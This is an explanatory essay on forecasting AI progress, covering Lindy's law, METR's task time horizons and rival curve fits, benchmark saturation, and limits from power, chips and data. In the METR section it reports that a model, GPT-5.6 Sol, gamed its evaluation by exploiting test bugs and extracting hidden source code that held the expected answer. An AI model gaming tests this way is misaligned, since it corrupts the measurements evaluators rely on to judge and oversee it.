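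of lasting at least another s years. The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its chance of lasting another two years is 7/9, or 78 per cent, so there is a 22 per cent chance that it ends sooner. The median is seven more years. An "end" here means any change in the trend's shape, so the 22 per cent includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

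The formula's predictions are very vague. It gives a 95 per cent chance that a seven-year-old trend will last between two months and 273 years more. The median remaining time is seven years, but *statistics for lazy people part 1* shows that the same formula has an infinite mean, because very long survival is too likely for the mean to be finite.

The exact percentage also depends on an assumption about lifetimes that the slogan leaves out. Cook (2012), in *the lindy effect*, derives the law from a power-law distribution of lifetimes, in which something of age t has a (t/(t + s))^c chance of lasting another s years. Setting c to 1 gives the usual formula. Setting c to 2 makes the *mean* remaining life equal to the present age, which is an equally natural reading of "about as long again". The median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is then only 2.9 years, and the chance that it ends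 within two years rises from 22 to 40 per cent. A forecaster can't determine c from the trend's age alone.

**A random moment.** The astrophysicist Richard Gott justified the formula by assuming that we observe a thing at a random point in its life. There is then a 50 per cent chance that we are seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case its future will be between a third and three times as long as its past. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott made this argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, so he gave it even odds of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

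Caves (2008) argues that the reasoning fails once you know the age. If you meet someone serving a four-year term of office, there is a 50 per cent chance, before you ask when it began, that more than half of it remains. If you then learn that it began three years ago, you know that one year is left, but Gott's rule gives a median of three more years. Even when you observe something at a random moment, you also need to know how long such things usually last, and Gott's rule is correct only for one particular distribution of lifetimes.

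People also probably don't observe trends at random moments. When a trend has become impressive or has just begun to falter, they tend to ask whether it will end.

Lindy's law can also be derived without assuming that we observe a trend at a random moment. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it arises even if the risk of ending doesn't decline with age. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows what that risk is. Each year that it survives is evidence that the risk is low. If all rates seemed equally likely at the start, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of exactly t/(t + s) of lasting another s years. This is a better justification, but it replaces an assumption about the observer with one about the rates. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories of things but not for others.

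**No knowledge of the mechanism.** Astral Codex Ten illustrates the law with a geyser. If you know nothing about geysers and a sign says this one last erupted ten minutes ago, you should expect another eruption fairly soon, with a median wait of ten minutes. If you then learn that it erupts about every ninety minutes, you should expect to wait about eighty minutes when the sign says ten, and about ten when it says eighty. A longer time since the last eruption now means a shorter expected wait, whereas under the law it would mean a longer one.

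Even a rough idea of how something works can improve the forecast. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Caves calculates that the rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Giving each of the thirty clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26 per cent. They won in 2005, although one win doesn't prove much. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable timescale. AI progress has several, such as the time it takes to build a data centre and how long companies can keep multiplying their spending.

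**An arbitrary start date.** The choice of 2019 matters a great deal:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years | Median further life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 4 years |
| Large-scale training, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 14 years |
| Kurzweil's computing trend, about 1900 | 126 years | 1.6% | 126 years |

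One technological trend can end while another continues, as when clock speeds stopped rising but transistor counts kept growing. A forecaster who wants a reassuring or alarming answer can usually find a start date that produces it.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies the law to the wheeled huts that once took swimmers down to the sea. The earliest evidence of them is from 1735, and they had almost disappeared by the early 1920s. In 1745, the median forecast would have been ten more years, but they had more than 170 left. In 1900, it would have been another 165 years, but they had about 20 left. For any lifetime, the median forecast is too short during the first half and too long during the second.

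Lindy's law is still a useful check on overconfidence. Someone who says that a seven-year-old trend will almost certainly end within two years needs evidence beyond the fact that all trends end. Someone who is certain that it will last another twenty years also needs evidence, since under the law the chance of that is only 26 per cent.

### When a model of the mechanism does better

Astral Codex Ten says it is best to understand the process behind a trend, and recommends Lindy's law only when nobody does. Its example is an epidemic. Suppose each infected person at first infects two others. In the simplest model, infections start to decline once half of the population has caught the disease, and about 80 per cent catch it in the end. That is 80,000 people in a town of 100,000 and 8 million in a city of 10 million. The first thousand cases could look the same in both places, so a forecaster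 can estimate the speed of the epidemic from them but needs the size of the population to predict the ceiling.

Clock speeds show how poor a guide Lindy's law can be. In 2003 they had been rising for about thirty years, so the law would have implied a 6 per cent chance that they would stop rising within two years. Dennard's rules were much more informative, because they implied that chips would overheat if clock speeds kept rising after the voltage stopped falling. Engineers could measure both voltage and heat without knowing the history of clock speeds.

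When growth is fast, a large error in the estimated limit changes the predicted date of the slowdown only slightly, as with Bartlett's bottles and Hubbert's oil. A rough model of the mechanism may therefore predict when growth will slow much better than how high the curve will go.

A model of the mechanism therefore forecasts better than both curve fitting and Lindy's law when people can measure the limiting factor separately from the curve and getting around that factor would take longer than the forecast covers. Hubbert's forecast met both conditions for a few decades, until drillers learned to get oil out of shale. The lithography experts of 1977 had a correct formula, but better lenses were on sale a year later, so extending the trend would have given them a better forecast.

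## Are AI capabilities already levelling off?

Most tests of AI models can't show whether progress is slowing, because their scores stop at 100 per cent and would level off even if progress continued. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, devised a measure with no maximum, called the "time horizon". It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's chart of these horizons is now the main evidence in the argument about levelling off, and people on both sides have fitted curves to it.

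### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timings for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those. A model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

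Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α stands for the model's ability and β for how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with α = 6 and β = 1 would have a horizon of 64 minutes. (This curve is also S-shaped, but it describes one model on many tasks, not progress over time.)

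A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes them much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours, and notes that most real work is less clearly specified than the test tasks.

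| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's release of its current task set in January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

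METR (2026) reported with the January release that the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, between 2019 and early 2026. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, about every three months by METR's January estimate and every four by most later estimates, so the line on a logarithmic plot has bent slightly upwards. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the release, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizeable share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Growth would still be exponential if the doubling time returned to seven months.

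The individual horizons are very uncertain. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote for METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task set, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals had usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as fewer tasks remained that the best models couldn't do.

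The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it, which could happen if, for example, METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

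By May 2026 the task set had become too easy. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the value for Claude Mythos Preview is weak evidence of how far above 16 hours the model was. In June, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

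METR updated the chart in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

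### A forecast that growth had already slowed

The best-known argument that AI is levelling off comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. If they were right, the time horizon METR measures was already past its largest gains.

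This result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a model with a four-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues instead minimized the squared error in raw time. If a curve predicts 8 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes, the error is 4 minutes, or 16 when squared. If it misses GPT-5's horizon by only 10 per cent, the error is about 14 minutes, or nearly 190 when squared, which is about twelve times as large.

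The years of exponential growth before 2024 therefore have little effect on a curve fitted this way. The fit depends mainly on the last few models, whose horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes. An S-curve can fit these closely because its middle is nearly straight. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had not chosen its curve to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

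METR considered a logistic curve but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing and early data provide very little information about a ceiling.

### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues also wanted to explain why growth might slow, so they built a second model with two components. One is base capability, which comes from larger models and more data. The other is reasoning, which companies have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so that a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. The formula is

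horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning became the main source of improvement just as gains in base capability were slowing. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

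They support the model with a theorem about products of S-curves. Take k components, each following a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 1, and space their inflection points evenly, a time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the standard S-curve and x is time. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, so that the components flatten one after another. It then gives bounds for three periods. Before time zero, the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

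f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last one it stays between a quarter and 1.

The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates. Each component grows at a rate of about 1 until its inflection point and then soon stops, so the product's growth rate is roughly the number of components that haven't yet flattened. With five components, it starts at 5 and falls to 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The product can look exponential for a long time while its growth rate falls in small steps.

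This soundly explains how a trend can outlast each of its causes, much as growth in transistor counts outlasted several ways of packing components together. However, the theorem predicts that growth slows throughout the middle period, while METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because its two components can have different slopes and reasoning starts late, but the theorem allows neither. The theorem also covers a fixed list of components. If researchers keep adding new ones, the product needn't flatten, and Ge and colleagues say that forecasting AI then depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to others.

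Some evidence also points against an early plateau in base capability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer when they can't write out their reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). On 43 sets of questions, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. If base capability followed an S-curve with an inflection point in November 2024, it could at most double after that date, so yearly doubling couldn't continue for long. However, the yearly rate is an average over seven years and could hide a recent slowdown.

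### Which of the two curves failed

Astral Codex Ten puts the AI forecast from Ge and colleagues' paper at the top of a mock ranking. The essay shows the paper's S-curve with a star marking the next model released, to show that the forecast failed almost at once. That is a fair criticism of the simple S-curve, but the two-part model needs a separate check.

GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older task set. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. METR had already added a higher value to the chart, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. One value with such a wide interval couldn't refute the curve, but Claude Opus 4.6 then reached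 about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The newer task set gives somewhat higher values, including 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, which would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are still far above that.

The two-part model's forecasts were also too low. Up to July 2026, they are nearly the same as those of an exponential that doubles every seven months. Starting from one hour in February 2025, that exponential reaches about four hours in April 2026, a quarter of what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's long-run trend was too low as well, so this error doesn't favour either forecast. The two diverge after July 2026, so measurements up to May can't show which is right. METR's November finding that some capabilities were still growing exponentially counts against a plateau, though it's only a few months of evidence.

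Ge and colleagues were more careful than their critics sometimes suggest. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either that or a levelling-off. They also admitted that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their models had more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they had assumed base capability and reasoning multiply together. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast.

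### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion in a form that holds up better. He reanalysed METR's results with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Unlike METR's own curve, which treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard, Moss's model lets their difficulty vary.

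He then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve means that growth speeds up, a power law allows either faster or slower growth than exponential, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four fitted almost equally well, including on a test of how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Their forecasts were very different:

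| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

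The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, which Moss thinks are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. The first three shapes give dates for month-long tasks that are within a year of each other. Whether there is a nearby ceiling matters far more than which kind of growth comes before it, but the data provided the least information about the ceiling. Moss also tried a hyperbolic curve, but the data hardly changed his starting assumption about when it would reach infinity, so they contained almost no information about that date.

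METR's side pointed out in reply that Moss had used only the newer results, which begin around 2023, and predicted that the alternatives would fit the older ones badly. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none captured the change of pace around 2024. The power law tended towards faster-than-exponential growth, so it did not support a gradual slowdown.

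The reanalysis also started a dispute about reliability. Moss calculated that the horizons at 80 per cent success were about a tenth as long as METR's, because a few very hard tasks of a given length lower the average. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task times for real differences in difficulty, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. Moss's forecasts predate Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, whose results rule out the lowest ceilings his saturating curve allowed.

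### Is each doubling an equal gain?

All these forecasts assume that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big an advance as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty rise with the time a task takes a human in whatever way best fitted the results, provided that longer tasks were never counted as easier.

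Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked their method by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out. It did better than the best of METR's methods on all twelve measures, mainly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

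Even so, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend on METR's chart. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into the time a human would need. When they rescaled those estimates to fit the chart, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's method forces a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time, so it seems to have measured ability quite well but converted it into human time slightly inaccurately.

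The result matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the set. A change in the horizon's slope could therefore reflect the tasks rather than the models. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult than two-day ones, the horizon could rise sharply while ability improves at its usual pace. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall and appear to have reached a limit even if ability keeps improving.

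### Why test scores flatten

The best AI model scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when the research organization Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate better models from worse ones.

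If ability corresponds to the logarithm of the odds of success, as it does in METR's formula, then scores on such a test would follow an S-curve even if ability grew at a constant rate. Going from 5 to 97.6 per cent adds about 6.7 to the log-odds and 93 points to the score. An equal gain in ability over the following fourteen months would raise the score to 99.997 per cent, an increase of less than two and a half points.

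(The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which left 43 problems in the tier instead of 50. Such errors can also make scores flatten below 100 per cent, since even a perfect model would fail a question with a wrong answer key.)

Test makers respond by writing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers fields such as chip design, biology and law, and the best model scored 12 per cent. Plots of old tests show a row of S-curves, and new tests make AI look as if it fails at nearly everything, but neither shows whether ability is levelling off.

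The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, using item-response theory to put models and tests on one scale. Newer tests can therefore keep measuring progress when models score near the maximum on older ones. Epoch's scores for the best models are 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was slightly faster.

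The points have no natural unit, so a steady gain of 14 a year may look linear even if capabilities are growing exponentially. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, which matches the recent trend on METR's chart. The agreement is reassuring, although both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark.

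Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after an investigation inside the company, concluded that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. It relied partly on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result. Critics made this complaint in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) and elsewhere. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts the result but acknowledges that public models alone could suggest an unchanged rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.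 Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, which would raise its growth rate more than the industry's.

### Slower gains on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart and Epoch's index are both misleading, because companies' records of their own work show much less growth. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its models completed real research tasks of different lengths. Naam first saw no growth in them. In November, OpenAI released a longer series produced with an improved method. He now finds growth, but far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

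The levels are also much lower. At 80 per cent success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work and nine minutes for Google's. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

Part of this gap may come from how METR measures human time. It times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three or four. Real tasks are also messier, and METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A constant gap wouldn't matter much for long, because at a doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months.

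A gap that keeps growing would be more serious, because it would mean that capability on real work is growing more slowly. The data are the best evidence for levelling off in any of the sources, but they cover only a few months at one company. They may also understate progress, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work. The success rate on one-hour tasks could stay the same while the tasks got harder. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test old and new models on the same set of real tasks.

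METR's November update also found weaknesses in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, which may explain why models are weaker at judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America. But a single low score can't show whether progress has levelled off. GPT-4 scored badly on hour-long coding tasks in 2023, shortly before the steepest part of the rise. To show that judgement has levelled off, METR would have to repeat the same tests on later models and find little improvement.

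### Which ceilings the data exclude

Suppose that Claude Mythos Preview really had a horizon of 16 hours, and that the horizon had been following a logistic curve all along. If we also knew the early growth rate exactly, we could calculate where an exponential with no ceiling would have been by then:

| Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 80% | 80 hours |
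| 32 hours | 50% | 32 hours |
| 80 hours | 20% | 20 hours |
| 160 hours | 10% | 17.8 hours |

METR's horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but a ceiling of 20 hours would have put the model's horizon at a fifth of the exponential trend, which should have shown up as a sharp slowdown. Instead, horizons rose faster than before. A ceiling of 32 hours is hard to rule out from this one measurement, and ceilings of 80 or 160 hours are practically indistinguishable from no ceiling. Since 160 hours is about a month of full-time work, we can't tell from the data whether AI will get stuck at tasks of a few days or a few weeks, or keep improving.

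The effect of the lower ceilings should be visible quickly, though. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 64 hours by November without a slowdown, but only about 26 hours if the ceiling were 32 hours. METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially fits growth without a slowdown better, at least for tasks that a program can check.

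## How close is AI to limits on energy, chips, data and money?

METR's results fit both a ceiling at tasks that take people a few weeks and no ceiling at all. But forecasters can also look for limits in the supply of the electricity, chips, data and money that AI development uses. How much these limits matter depends on how much more of each input further progress needs.

### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

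In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell as a power of training compute, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase, and this pattern held across many such increases.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

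loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. As the budget grows, it is best to increase both at about the same rate. The part of the loss above 1.69 then falls roughly as compute^(−0.15). Ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of it, a hundred times removes half, and ten thousand times removes three quarters.

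The pace of improvement depends heavily on whether the inputs can keep multiplying. If compute grows fivefold a year, the excess loss halves about every three years. If a developer instead added an amount of compute equal to its current total each year, the first halving would take 99 years.

In the scaling-law formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but by less and less. The formula predicts only the loss, though, and a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do. METR's time horizons doubled several times a year while the loss fell slowly. So scaling laws are a good reason to expect slower progress once inputs stop multiplying, but we can't use them to predict how capable AI will be by then.

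### The physics of computation

The most distant limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses 700 watts to do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second. At Landauer's limit, the energy it uses for one operation could erase 120 million bits, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires erasing perhaps a thousand. Energy efficiency could therefore improve roughly 100,000-fold before reaching the limit, and computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further.

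Present chip technology will stop improving long before that. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy that ordinary silicon chips must use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the minimum lost to leakage. They estimated that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) puts recent improvement at 28 per cent a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

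Training compute has grown much faster than efficiency because companies buy more chips and run them for longer. If efficiency alone had to provide fivefold growth each year, the 200-fold gain would be used up in just over three years.

### Training data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. A 2024 revision estimated that people had published about 300 trillion usable tokens of text, and that models would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The forecast changed partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to replace carefully edited sources, and partly because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four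 times was almost as good as training on new text.

The best amount of training data grows only with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. That is over 50 times the largest run Epoch AI knew of, xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. Images, video and audio add to the supply of text. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated the total supply for 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

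Developers can also have models write new training text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024) warned that models degrade if each generation learns mostly from the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) found that this did not happen when the synthetic text supplemented the original human text instead of replacing it.

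Reinforcement learning depends even less on human writing, but it needs problems whose answers a program can check, and a lot of compute to attempt them. Developers who run short of text can therefore keep training models by spending more on chips and electricity, which are in shorter supply.

### Electric power

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers would hit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimated that a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger if the trend continued. By then chips should be about four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic should double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

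That is a small part of the 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States, but a very large amount for one customer. An aluminium smelter, among the factories that use the most electricity, draws about one gigawatt. Epoch AI thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and that a developer could get 2 to 45 gigawatts by spreading a training run over several regions.

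Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI, working with the American electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, now expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest site in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was at about 946 megawatts. At the same pace, the record would pass 9 gigawatts around the middle of 2029, about a year earlier than projected.

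Supplying enough electricity for all data centres together is also becoming a problem. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, compared with 4 to 5 per cent today. These figures are about 60 per cent higher than EPRI expected two years earlier, according to Marshall's *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (2026).

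Still, the power supply can be expanded. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power the chips would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, and that developers could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. Developers with enough money and time can therefore get past this limit, but three to five years is a long delay for a trend that grows fivefold every year.

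Continued exponential growth in AI would eventually require absurd amounts of energy, as in Murphy's waste heat calculations. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If that doubled every ten months, it would match humanity's current total energy use in about eight years.

### Chips and memory

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest developers' use of them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

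The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of that year. If they started at 20 per cent and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five, after which they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

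Computing power for running AI models is already in short supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Both figures are rough because nobody knows how large the models behind the demand are. But the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which is consistent with a shortage.

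Memory is a particular problem for AI chips, which need fast memory beside the processor to hold the model and the text it is working on. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this memory at 63 per cent of the cost of the chips' components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Ordinary computers are affected too. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson cites a type of computer memory whose price rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects shortages to get worse until new factories open in 2028.

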